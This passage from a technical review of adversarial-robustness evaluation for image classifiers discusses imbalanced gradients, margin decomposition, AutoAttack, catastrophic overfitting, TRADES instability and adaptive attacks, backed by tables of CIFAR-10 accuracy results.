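$D_1$ holds the pixels where the wrong-class term dominates, and $D_2$ holds those where the true-class term does. Suppose that at four pixels the gradient of $s_{\max}$ is (1, −2, 3, 1) and that of $-s_y$ is (−4, 5, −1, 2). The fourth pixel doesn't count because its two gradient values have the same sign. The true-class term dominates the first two pixels, where the sums are −3 and 3, so $r_2 = |−3| + |3| = 6$. The wrong-class term dominates the third, where the sum is 2, so $r_1 = 2$ and the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is 3.

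They averaged the ratio over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for several networks, including one they trained themselves with standard adversarial training. Its ratio was low, far below those of the networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the bilateral method. Attacks confirmed the difference. On the network with standard adversarial training, PGD on either term alone was weaker than PGD on the whole margin, as expected when both terms carry useful information. On those three defenses and a fourth, "sensible" adversarial training, PGD that only raised $s_{\max}$ was stronger than PGD on the whole margin.

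The ratio is a warning sign and does not measure how robust a network is. The MART defense had a higher ratio than sensible training, but its accuracy under attack was over 11 points higher. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image, and it can fall as an attack moves away from that image.

### Splitting the margin

Ma and colleagues built an attack, margin decomposition, that starts with one term and only later uses the whole margin. Each run has 100 steps:

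1. For the first 20 steps, the attack either raises $s_{\max}$ or lowers $s_y$, alternating between the two from one restart to the next.
2. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximizes the ordinary margin loss from wherever the first stage ended.

Both stages begin with steps of $2\epsilon$ and shrink them smoothly. The order matters somewhat. On the adversarial interpolation network, putting the whole margin first reduced the attack's success rate from 45.18% to 43.17%.

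The team attacked 17 defenses based on adversarial training. The table compares PGD alone, the best of four established untargeted attacks (including PGD), margin decomposition, and AutoAttack. JARN-AT1 combines single-step adversarial training with a penalty that makes input gradients resemble natural images. The bilateral network is a different release from the two in the 2020 survey.

| Defense | PGD (%) | Best established attack (%) | Margin decomposition (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
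|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 45.32 | 44.70 | 44.45 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 50.85 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 44.89 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral training | 61.20 | 44.73 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Sensible training | 60.61 | 46.32 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36 | 19.36 | 17.32 | 16.55 |

Ma and colleagues counted a defense as susceptible if their attack left its accuracy more than two points lower than the best established attack did. Six of the 17 met this test: the last five in the table and Ding and colleagues' max-margin training. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and JARN-AT1 qualifies by only 0.04 points while a seventh defense misses by the same amount. The results for that seventh defense and max-margin training may also have been swapped, since their clean accuracies are swapped between the paper's tables. The finding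 that PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of four defenses is much firmer than the count of six.

Splitting the margin also doesn't account for everything that PGD missed. On the network trained with adversarial interpolation, it lowered accuracy by 28 points compared with PGD, but AutoAttack lowered it by another 8.6. Croce and Hein's results suggest where some of that further drop came from. Changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered this network's accuracy by 20 points, and adding targets lowered it by another 12, far more than on the Mądry network.

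Imbalanced gradients did not weaken AutoAttack much either. When the team replaced two of its four attacks with their own versions, accuracy fell at most 0.40 points below the AutoAttack result on any of the 17 networks. On the standard network, accuracy was 44.45% under both ensembles.

### Label smoothing

Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use some form of label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Ma and colleagues argue that this pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards equality and makes them respond less to changes in the image. The wrong-class term then has a small gradient, and the true-class term dominates.

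They tested this by training the same architecture with and without label smoothing, using a strong smoothing parameter of 0.5.

| Training | PGD (%) | Margin decomposition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Standard adversarial training, with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Label smoothing raised the imbalance ratio in both cases. It also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD by almost six points but hardly changed its accuracy under the stronger attack, so testing with PGD alone would have suggested that the network had become more robust.

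This is good evidence that label smoothing can cause the problem, but in the adversarially trained network it produced a gap of only 6.6 points between the two attacks, compared with 22 to 28 points in the three published defenses. Those defenses also generate their training images differently from the standard recipe, so label smoothing is probably only part of the cause. The team suggested mechanisms for max-margin training, sensible training and JARN-AT1 but ran no comparable experiment. For instance, they suspect that max-margin training equalizes the distances to all the wrong classes and so has an effect similar to label smoothing.

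### Comparing the scores of different attacks

An evaluator can look for masked gradients by comparing the attacks inside AutoAttack. If two gradient attacks on the same network give very different results, misleading gradients have weakened at least one of them. It is also a warning sign if the gradient-free Square Attack beats a gradient attack. The figures below are CIFAR-10 accuracies from Croce and Hein's survey, and the gap is the difference in accuracy under the two Auto-PGD attacks.

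| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR (%) | Gap (points) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 0.47 | 53.10 |
| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 2.18 | 59.43 |
| Early-stopped | 57.00 | 53.43 | 3.57 | 61.37 |
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 37.29 | 27.13 | 59.12 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 37.54 | 33.86 | 66.88 |
| Sensible training | 56.64 | 35.93 | 20.71 | 61.30 |
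| Pang, with adversarial training | 57.07 | 43.50 | 13.57 | 49.73 |
| Pang, without adversarial training | 89.48 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 35.82 |
| Atzmon | 79.67 | 41.16 | 38.51 | 47.99 |

The Mądry network shows neither sign of masking. The two gradient attacks on it agree to within half a point, and the Square Attack does more than eight points worse than both. Across the survey, 16 CIFAR-10 networks lost fewer than ten points at radius 8/255. The gap between the two gradient attacks was below four points for all of them except the max-margin network, where it was 8.4. It was above 13 for all seven networks on which cross-entropy attacks gave misleading results.

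The Square Attack is a less sensitive test. It beat cross-entropy on five of those seven networks but did worse than cross-entropy on the network with sensible training and on one of the two bilaterally trained ones. A win by a wide margin still matters. On the k-winners-take-all network, whose outputs are discontinuous, the Square Attack beat even targeted DLR by 12 points.

The Square Attack beat both Auto-PGD attacks by two points on the Mądry MNIST network. This network does mask its gradients mildly, since individual Auto-PGD runs stall on images that have adversarial versions. But restarts counter the effect, and five of them were enough to lower the network's accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy from 90.57% to 89.40%, more than halfway to the Square Attack's result.

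The Square Attack can narrowly beat a gradient attack even when the gradient attack's estimate of robustness is nearly right. One MNIST network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97% and targeted DLR reduced it to 94.88%, so targeted DLR overestimated the network's robustness by at most 1.56 points. The gap between the attacks is sometimes larger. On an MNIST network from Jang and colleagues, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.00% and targeted DLR reduced it to 93.56%.

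### When the checks find nothing

Evaluators often check for the symptoms of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. Ma and colleagues ran these checks on the four most imbalanced defenses and found no clear problem. PGD beat a single-step attack, as it should, and an attack with no effective limit on the change succeeded on every image. Adversarial images made on an undefended network mostly failed, and the gradient-free attack SPSA did slightly worse than PGD. They also tried 100,000 random points in the threat set for each of 1,000 images that survived PGD, and found no adversarial example. Yet PGD had overestimated the robustness of these networks by more than 20 points.

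Extra computation didn't expose the problem either. On the adversarial interpolation network, a single 40-step attack left 72.48% accuracy and 100 restarts of 400 steps left 70.70%, while margin decomposition left 45.07%. Even the SPSA result was misleading, because SPSA also maximizes a loss, and flaws in that loss can weaken it. Splitting the margin in two raised SPSA's success rate on this network from 24.80% to 40.30%.

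Evaluators still use the large-radius check. *Keep It Real* (2025), which tests defenses that compress images, argues that a network that fails consistently at large radii is more likely to be genuinely robust at small ones. One model in that study kept its accuracy even at a large radius, which is good evidence of masking. But the four imbalanced defenses all failed at the largest radius and their apparent robustness at 8/255 was still badly inflated, so the check is informative only when the attack fails at the large radius.

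Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of checking into six automatic tests that examine an attack as it runs. They flag an image if:

- its gradient is zero or cannot be computed;
- the loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very close to it;
- the attack passes through an adversarial image but returns a later one that is not adversarial;
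- the loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps;
- the attack fools a simplified substitute for the network but not the network itself;
- even an attack with no limit on the change fails.

The third test revealed a mistake in the PGD implementations of four popular libraries, which returned the last image of the run even if an earlier one had fooled the network. Evaluators who used them could therefore report too high a robust accuracy even when the network masked nothing. But a network with imbalanced gradients could plausibly pass all six tests, since its gradients exist, the attack converges and an unlimited attack succeeds. Pintor and colleagues make the general point by comparing their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

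Recording the whole course of an attack doesn't establish whether a model is robust either, though the direct evidence is thin. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, and followed 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images per network. At radius 0.2, a network trained against attacks at radius 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, while one trained at radius 0.2 had 68.24%. Yet their average loss curves looked similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440 respectively. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss curve is little indication of robustness.

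The comparison is flawed because the loss curves come from attacks at radius 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are to be expected. Their gradients did differ in how steadily they kept the same direction. At the start of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network with steadier gradients was far less robust at the larger radius, which is a reason not to treat steady gradients as a sign of robustness. The study used one architecture with two convolutional layers and did not run AutoAttack, so it provides little evidence about large networks.

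Diagnostic results also apply only to the weights tested, not to the training method. The TRADES network in the 2020 survey shows no large gap between the results of different gradient attacks. But according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, Li and colleagues found that certain hyperparameters can make TRADES models mask their gradients and look more robust than they are. The review adds that no single procedure yet handles gradient masking in all kinds of model.

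## Training experiments that change the inner attack

The networks in the 2020 survey differ in architecture, training data, loss and inner attack, so their drops in robust accuracy under AutoAttack cannot alone show which of these choices makes a published figure reliable. A better test is to train the same architecture several times, changing only one of the other choices, and attack the resulting networks with AutoAttack.

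### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training computes its loss on the images that the inner attack finds. Let $A_\theta(x)$ be the image that the inner attack produces from $x$ against a network with weights $\theta$. The weights now matter twice, because they determine both how the network classifies the altered image and which altered image the attack finds. The training loss can therefore be low because the network is robust,

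$$L(\theta, A_\theta(x), y) \;\approx\; \max_{z \in S(x)} L(\theta, z, y) \;\approx\; 0,$$

or because the attack misses the bad images:

$$L(\theta, A_\theta(x), y) \;\ll\; \max_{z \in S(x)} L(\theta, z, y).$$

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) makes this argument about training with a single gradient step and calls the second outcome a "degenerate" minimum. The usual single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. It finds the worst image in the threat set if the loss is linear there. A flexible network can therefore reach a low training loss by curving its loss surface until the linear approximation is bad. In the paper's experiments, single-step attacks on networks trained this way produced images that even undefended networks classified easily. The attack itself had become worse, so the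 networks had not just learned to recognize its pattern.

Each training update treats the altered images as fixed data, so no single update is directly optimized to make the attack fail. But if the weights reach a state in which the attack fails, the training loss is low, and further training has little tendency to move them out of that state.

A longer inner attack is harder to defeat in this way. FGSM uses the gradient at one point, so it fails if the loss bends between that point and the edge of the threat set. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and starts each attack from a new random point, so the network's gradients would have to be misleading along many paths. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) lists multi-step training as one of two remedies, though it takes more computation. The other is to add adversarial images made against separate, already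 trained networks, which the weights being trained cannot influence. No theorem guarantees that PGD training avoids the degenerate minimum, so the case for it rests on experiments.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at radius 8/255 and attacked it throughout training. At first, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was finding images that raised the loss almost as much as PGD's did. Then, around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues had identified this kind of failure earlier and named it catastrophic overfitting.

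Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the collapse one weight update at a time. In a run at radius 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 updates. Lin counted "abnormal" examples, which are training images whose loss fell after the attack step that was meant to raise it. A few existed before the collapse. Their number was 19 times higher when the collapse began and about 66 times higher one pass later. Lin describes a vicious circle in which training on these images distorts the network further, which makes the attack fail on more images.

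Lin tested this account by changing the training. Leaving the abnormal examples out only delayed the collapse. Penalizing both their number and how they change the network's outputs prevented it at every radius tested, up to 32/255. Penalizing their number alone did not work, and the only part of the penalty that helped on its own was a limit on how far the attack may move their logits. The abnormal examples may therefore be more a result of the bent loss surface than its cause.

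Lin also removed weights at random from the first five layers of a network that had already collapsed. As the share of removed weights grew, accuracy under FGSM fell from 26% to 6%, but accuracy under PGD rose slightly. In a robust network, removing weights should lower both. The weights that protected this network against FGSM's single step therefore seem to have contributed nothing to real robustness.

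### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues proposed starting the single step from a random point in the threat set, with a step size of $1.25\epsilon$ and clipping afterwards. They suggested that this avoids collapse by making the training images more varied, since plain FGSM only produces changes of exactly $\pm\epsilon$.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the suggestion by running ten-step PGD as usual during training, then pushing every pixel's change to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ so that the changes no longer varied in size. The resulting networks were 50.64% accurate under a strong PGD attack (50 steps, ten restarts), compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0.00% for FGSM training. Varied changes are therefore unnecessary, but searching for the image in several steps matters.

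They found a simpler reason why the random start helps: it makes the change to the image smaller. With a step size of $\alpha = a\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{-\frac{a^3}{6} + \frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{1}{3}}$$

For $a = 1.25$ this equals about $0.89\epsilon$, or 7.1 brightness levels at a radius of 8. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the single step is more likely to find a bad image. If this explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no randomness should do about as well, and it did. When training was stopped before any collapse, its accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step of 8.

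A slightly shorter step stops helping once the radius is large enough. In these experiments, the random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was zero at 10/255.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM is exactly optimal if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere in the threat set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how far the gradient turns between an image and a random point nearby:

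$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ changes each pixel by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients at the two points are unrelated. In the FGSM run, the alignment dropped sharply at the collapse.

The drop alone does not show whether the bent surface caused the collapse or only accompanied it, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for poor alignment, called GradAlign, and kept the single-step inner attack. The collapse no longer occurred. This is strong evidence for the incentive argument, because the penalty keeps training out of the degenerate minimum without giving the inner attack extra steps. They also produced catastrophic overfitting in a network with one convolutional layer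 and a few filters, so it does not require a deep network with many weights.

Local linearity regularization, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a similar penalty but searches in several steps for the nearby point where the linear approximation is worst, rather than sampling one at random. This takes about as much computation as PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that such regularizers had not produced more robust networks than standard adversarial training. The only network in the 2020 survey that lost none of its reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was from Qin and colleagues, but their own test was so demanding that the result cannot be credited to the linear surface alone.

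Standard adversarial training seems to straighten the loss surface without an explicit penalty. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that this training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss near the data, which agrees with the linearity measurements of Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that adversarially trained networks are more robust than ordinary ones, but that simple attacks work about as well on them as complex ones. This would explain why better attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of these networks by only a few points in 2020. A straight loss surface makes a network's robustness easier to measure but does not make the network robust.

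### How many steps are enough?

Lin compared several inner attacks by training PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 30-pass schedule. The table gives the accuracy of the final weights under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how much higher accuracy was under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts than under AutoAttack. "Free" training takes gradient steps of size $\epsilon$ and updates the weights after each one. The strong-noise version of single-step training starts from points up to $2\epsilon$ away from the image.

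| Inner attack | 8/255 (%) | 12/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) | 32/255 (%) | PGD minus AutoAttack at 8/255 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 43.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.84 |
| "Free" training | 40.23 | 28.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.51 |
| Single step, strong noise | 44.43 | 30.32 | 19.06 | 6.78 | 3.48 |
| Single step, GradAlign | 44.82 | 30.05 | 19.60 | 7.89 | 2.95 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 42.97 | 28.63 | 18.52 | 3.77 | 2.30 |
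| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 46.95 | 33.30 | 22.29 | 11.48 | 3.72 |

At 8/255, none of the six methods collapsed, and each had a gap of two to four points between its PGD and AutoAttack accuracy. Ten-step PGD training had the largest gap. Training therefore does not need a multi-step inner attack to keep the drop on re-testing small, as long as it does not collapse. Extra steps do make the network more robust, since ten-step training was the best method at every radius.

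The zeros in the table also show how catastrophic overfitting differs from the failures of the defenses that collapsed in 2020. A catastrophically overfitted network fails under ordinary multi-step PGD, so any evaluator who runs that attack will notice. Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation kept more than 60% accuracy under ordinary PGD and failed only under other attacks.

Two-step training did not collapse at the largest radius, 32/255, but its results there are suspicious. The network was 11.24% accurate under PGD and 3.77% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack removed two thirds of its apparent robustness. With 20-step training, accuracy was 16.10% under PGD and 11.48% under AutoAttack. Even if PGD is a poor test at such a large radius, that would not explain why the two-step network lost so much more. Lin also found abnormal examples in multi-step training. Taking too few steps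 may therefore lead to gradual masking as well as sudden collapse.

The radius at which single-step training fails depends on the network and the data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, single-step training with a random start already left the larger WideResNet-34 with 0.00% accuracy under PGD, while two-step training gave 47.32% and ten-step training 53.70%. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, the PreActResNet-18 averaged 7.98% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points over three runs, evidently because training failed in only some of them.

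### The same number of steps, but another loss

TRADES keeps a multi-step inner attack but changes what it maximizes. Its training loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{z \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(z)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ and $p(z)$ are the network's probabilities for the original and altered images, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much they differ. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of robustness relative to clean accuracy. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the inner attack tries to change the prediction, whatever it is, and training tries to keep it the same.

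Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks this way with ten inner steps at radius 8/255. Two CIFAR-100 runs with identical settings but different random seeds came out very differently:

| Run | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
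| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 23.93 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 19.24 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network has higher accuracy than the other on clean images and under PGD, but it is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would therefore select the wrong network. On the unstable network, the Square Attack reduced accuracy by over six points more than any gradient attack in the ensemble, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

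Li and colleagues then repeated the training ten times at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under the Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100. The batch size is the number of images used for each weight update, and the learning rate sets how large the update is.

| $\beta$ | Batch 512, rate 0.1 | Batch 256, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.1 | Batch 128, rate 0.05 | Batch 128, rate 0.01 |
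|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Masking was most common with a small $\beta$, small batches and a high learning rate. These runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual, but lowering it in stages did not eliminate masking. With staged decay, all three runs at $\beta = 1$ were unstable, and average accuracy fell from 28.80% under PGD to 4.82% under AutoAttack. No runs at $\beta = 3$ or $\beta = 6$ were unstable.

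Instability also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, only one of 18 runs was unstable, and that one had $\beta = 1$. This fits the TRADES network's small drop on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 survey. Several later methods build on TRADES, as Ma and colleagues note in their overview. They include MART, which adds a loss that depends on which images the network misclassifies, and the methods of Carmon's and Alayrac's teams. The networks from those two teams also lost little in the survey, so a TRADES-style loss doesn't always mask gradients.

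What happens during an unstable run resembles catastrophic overfitting. In some passes through the data, the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, so the inner attack was helping it. Li and colleagues detected such episodes by asking how much further the loss could rise from the attack's final image $x^k$, according to a linear estimate:

$$\max_{z \in S(x)} \big\langle z - x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

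This value is zero if the attack has converged. In one run it began to rise sharply at the 102nd pass, while accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed. The weight gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches at the same point, but that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Some networks later recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update.

Li and colleagues based a remedy on that recovery. Whenever the estimate passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches to provoke a large update. On seeds that had produced unstable networks, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%. It also reduced the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack from 14.71 points to 4.51, close to the 4.31 points of regular runs.

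Li and colleagues blame the KL loss, because both sets of probabilities depend on the weights and the network can make them similar in ways that have little to do with the label. The evidence is suggestive, but settling the question would require training with PGD on cross-entropy at the same settings and counting the failures. The effect of $\beta$ also changes with the number of inner steps. Raising $\beta$ made training safer in the ten-step experiments, but it lowered accuracy under PGD when Lin used the TRADES loss with one random-start step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracy was 35.56% for $\beta = 1$ and 11.29% for $\beta = 6$, compared with 46.01% for cross-entropy.

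### Settings that papers seldom mention

Differences between training recipes can also come from settings unrelated to the attack. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that published methods used quite different values for such settings, even with the same architecture. One of these is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update to limit overfitting. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training and three common values of weight decay:

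| Weight decay | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 | 3.02 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 | 3.36 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 4.41 |

Changing only the weight decay shifted accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD and 5.76 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Both shifts are larger than the median drop of 2.9 points among the surviving networks in the 2020 survey. Mądry and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. In these experiments, that difference changed AutoAttack accuracy by about 3.5 points, so weight decay may account for a good part of the nine-point gap between the two teams' CIFAR-10 networks in the survey.

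Weight decay had much less effect on the gap between the two attacks, changing it by only 1.4 points. It mostly affects how robust the network is and has little influence on how far PGD overestimates that robustness. Weakening the inner attack, by contrast, widened the gap. Pang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks with a method that stops the inner attack early on images that already fool the network, and allows it more extra steps later in training. Depending on the schedule, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points under PGD but by 1.9 to 2.6 under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy rose by three to four points. If PGD had been the only test, the method would have seemed to improve clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

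These experiments only partly explain the largest drops in robust accuracy reported in 2020. Label smoothing accounts for only part of those drops, and the defenses that used it had also changed the inner attack. The missing experiment would keep the ordinary labels and replace only the PGD inner attack with the one from feature scattering or adversarial interpolation.

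## Adaptive attacks and the cases AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for a specific defense. The attacker studies the defense's paper and code, works out why existing attacks fail, and designs one that avoids the obstacle. For some defenses, robust accuracy has been far lower under adaptive attacks than under AutoAttack. None of these defenses is a plain network trained with PGD, so it is unclear how far the results apply to such networks.

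### Thirteen defenses examined by hand

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, re-examined thirteen defenses accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defenses that illustrated different ideas. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. The team circumvented all thirteen, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

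The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own. Most were ordinary gradient attacks with a better loss, and breaking one defense mainly took more effort. The developers of this defense, an ensemble whose members make different mistakes, had tested it with an attack of ten small steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different gradient attack then succeeded on the remaining images. AutoAttack also lowered the accuracy of this type of ensemble to about 1% or less, so a fixed test would have exposed the weakness.

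Other defenses had appeared robust because their developers tested them with attacks that optimized the wrong objective. One detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. It catches images made by PGD, which the network misclassifies with abnormally high confidence, and images made by attacks that look for the smallest change, which lie abnormally close to the decision boundary. Maximizing the usual loss more effectively would not have helped, because a higher loss did not make an image more likely to evade the detector. The team instead looked for altered images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. Once the attack was adjusted for the noise, the detector caught none of these images.

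Several of the thirteen defenses were also combined with adversarial training, but they added little robustness or reduced it. One defense blends the input with random other images and averages the predictions. Its developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the adversarially trained version. The adaptive attack reduced this to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the baseline model. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, made an adversarially trained network less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during training was too weak because it did not account for the random deletions, so the network trained on poor examples.

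### The k-winners-take-all case

Xiao and colleagues designed the k-winners-take-all network to mask its gradients. After each layer, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. If $k$ is 2 and a layer produces (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10), the next layer receives (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the next layer receives (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0), so two of its inputs change by about 0.5.

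Many such jumps occur within a very small distance of any image. Between them the loss is almost flat, so the gradient gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump.

This is the network with discontinuous outputs that was difficult to attack with AutoAttack in 2020. Croce and Hein tested a DenseNet-121 version on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031.

| Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.28 |
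| Developers' reported robust accuracy | 52.4 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34 |
| FAB | 79.28 |
| Square Attack | 20.44 |
| AutoAttack | 18.50 |

FAB did not break a single image, and the gradient-free Square Attack was by far the strongest of the four.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked two ResNet-18 versions at 8/255. PGD with 400 steps found adversarial images only by luck, and the loss fluctuated wildly. They then replaced the gradient with an estimate of the loss's average slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random changes to the image at each step. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0% for the network with ordinary training, compared with the 13.1% its developers had claimed, and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, compared with a claimed 50.0%.

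AutoAttack's 18.50% and the adaptive attack's 0% are not directly comparable because they describe different networks. A later study ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained version, for which it cites the 0.16% result, and measured 5.40%, so the gap on comparable networks is closer to five points. The adaptive attack also evaluated the network about two million times per image, compared with a few thousand for AutoAttack. Extra effort alone had lowered the Square Attack's result on the DenseNet to 8.0%, so the tailored design does not account for all of the adaptive attack's success.

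Even so, AutoAttack's result was too high, and the defense had made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training without the special activation gives far more than 0.16% robust accuracy.

### Should a fixed test replace adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate every defense. They argue that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust.

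They also point to AutoAttack's results on four of the thirteen defenses they attacked. They say AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely. One is k-winners-take-all, and the other appears to be ME-Net, although "completely" overstates their result on ME-Net. Their own attack left it with 15% accuracy, compared with 18.2% under AutoAttack. They could not lower the accuracy further even by removing the image reconstruction, and took this as a sign that the underlying network was somewhat robust.

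AutoAttack does not apply to many of the other defenses. Five of the thirteen can reject an input, so an attacker must also get a wrong output past a detector. One of these five defends a speech-recognition system instead of an image classifier. A sixth has no detector but is meant to resist changes to a few pixels, a threat AutoAttack does not cover.

Croce and Hein had found that even developers who tried to follow the published guidelines could produce poor evaluations, so they wanted a test whose strength did not depend on the person running it. The thirteen case studies support their concern and show that an adaptive attack can be weak, because nearly all of the developers in them had run one and still overestimated their defense's robustness.

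The two positions are compatible. Croce and Hein ask only that AutoAttack be the minimum test for a new defense, and Tramèr and colleagues accept non-adaptive attacks as a sanity check. They differ in emphasis, since Tramèr and colleagues want papers to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move the rest to an appendix. But a good adaptive attack takes skill and time, so nobody is likely to build one for every network on a leaderboard.

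### Searching for adaptive attacks automatically

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues tried to automate part of the expert's work. Their tool chooses among eight attacks, settings for those attacks and several loss functions. It can also attack a modified copy of the network, with a layer removed or a layer's gradient replaced by that of a smoother function. The resulting image still counts as adversarial only if the original network misclassifies it.

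The search first picks the modification that helps Auto-PGD most. It then tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack remains. The next round uses only the images on which the attacks chosen so far have failed, and three rounds produce a sequence of three attacks.

Yao and colleagues tested an automated search for adaptive attacks on 24 CIFAR-10 models. On ten models, the search found adversarial images for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of test cases compared with AutoAttack. On the other 14, the two methods differed by less than 0.7 points, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on three.

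The table shows some of the models. Wu and colleagues trained their network adversarially while also perturbing its weights. Yao and colleagues then tested this network alone and with two kinds of addition. Stutz and colleagues adversarially trained their network to have low confidence on altered images so that it can reject them.

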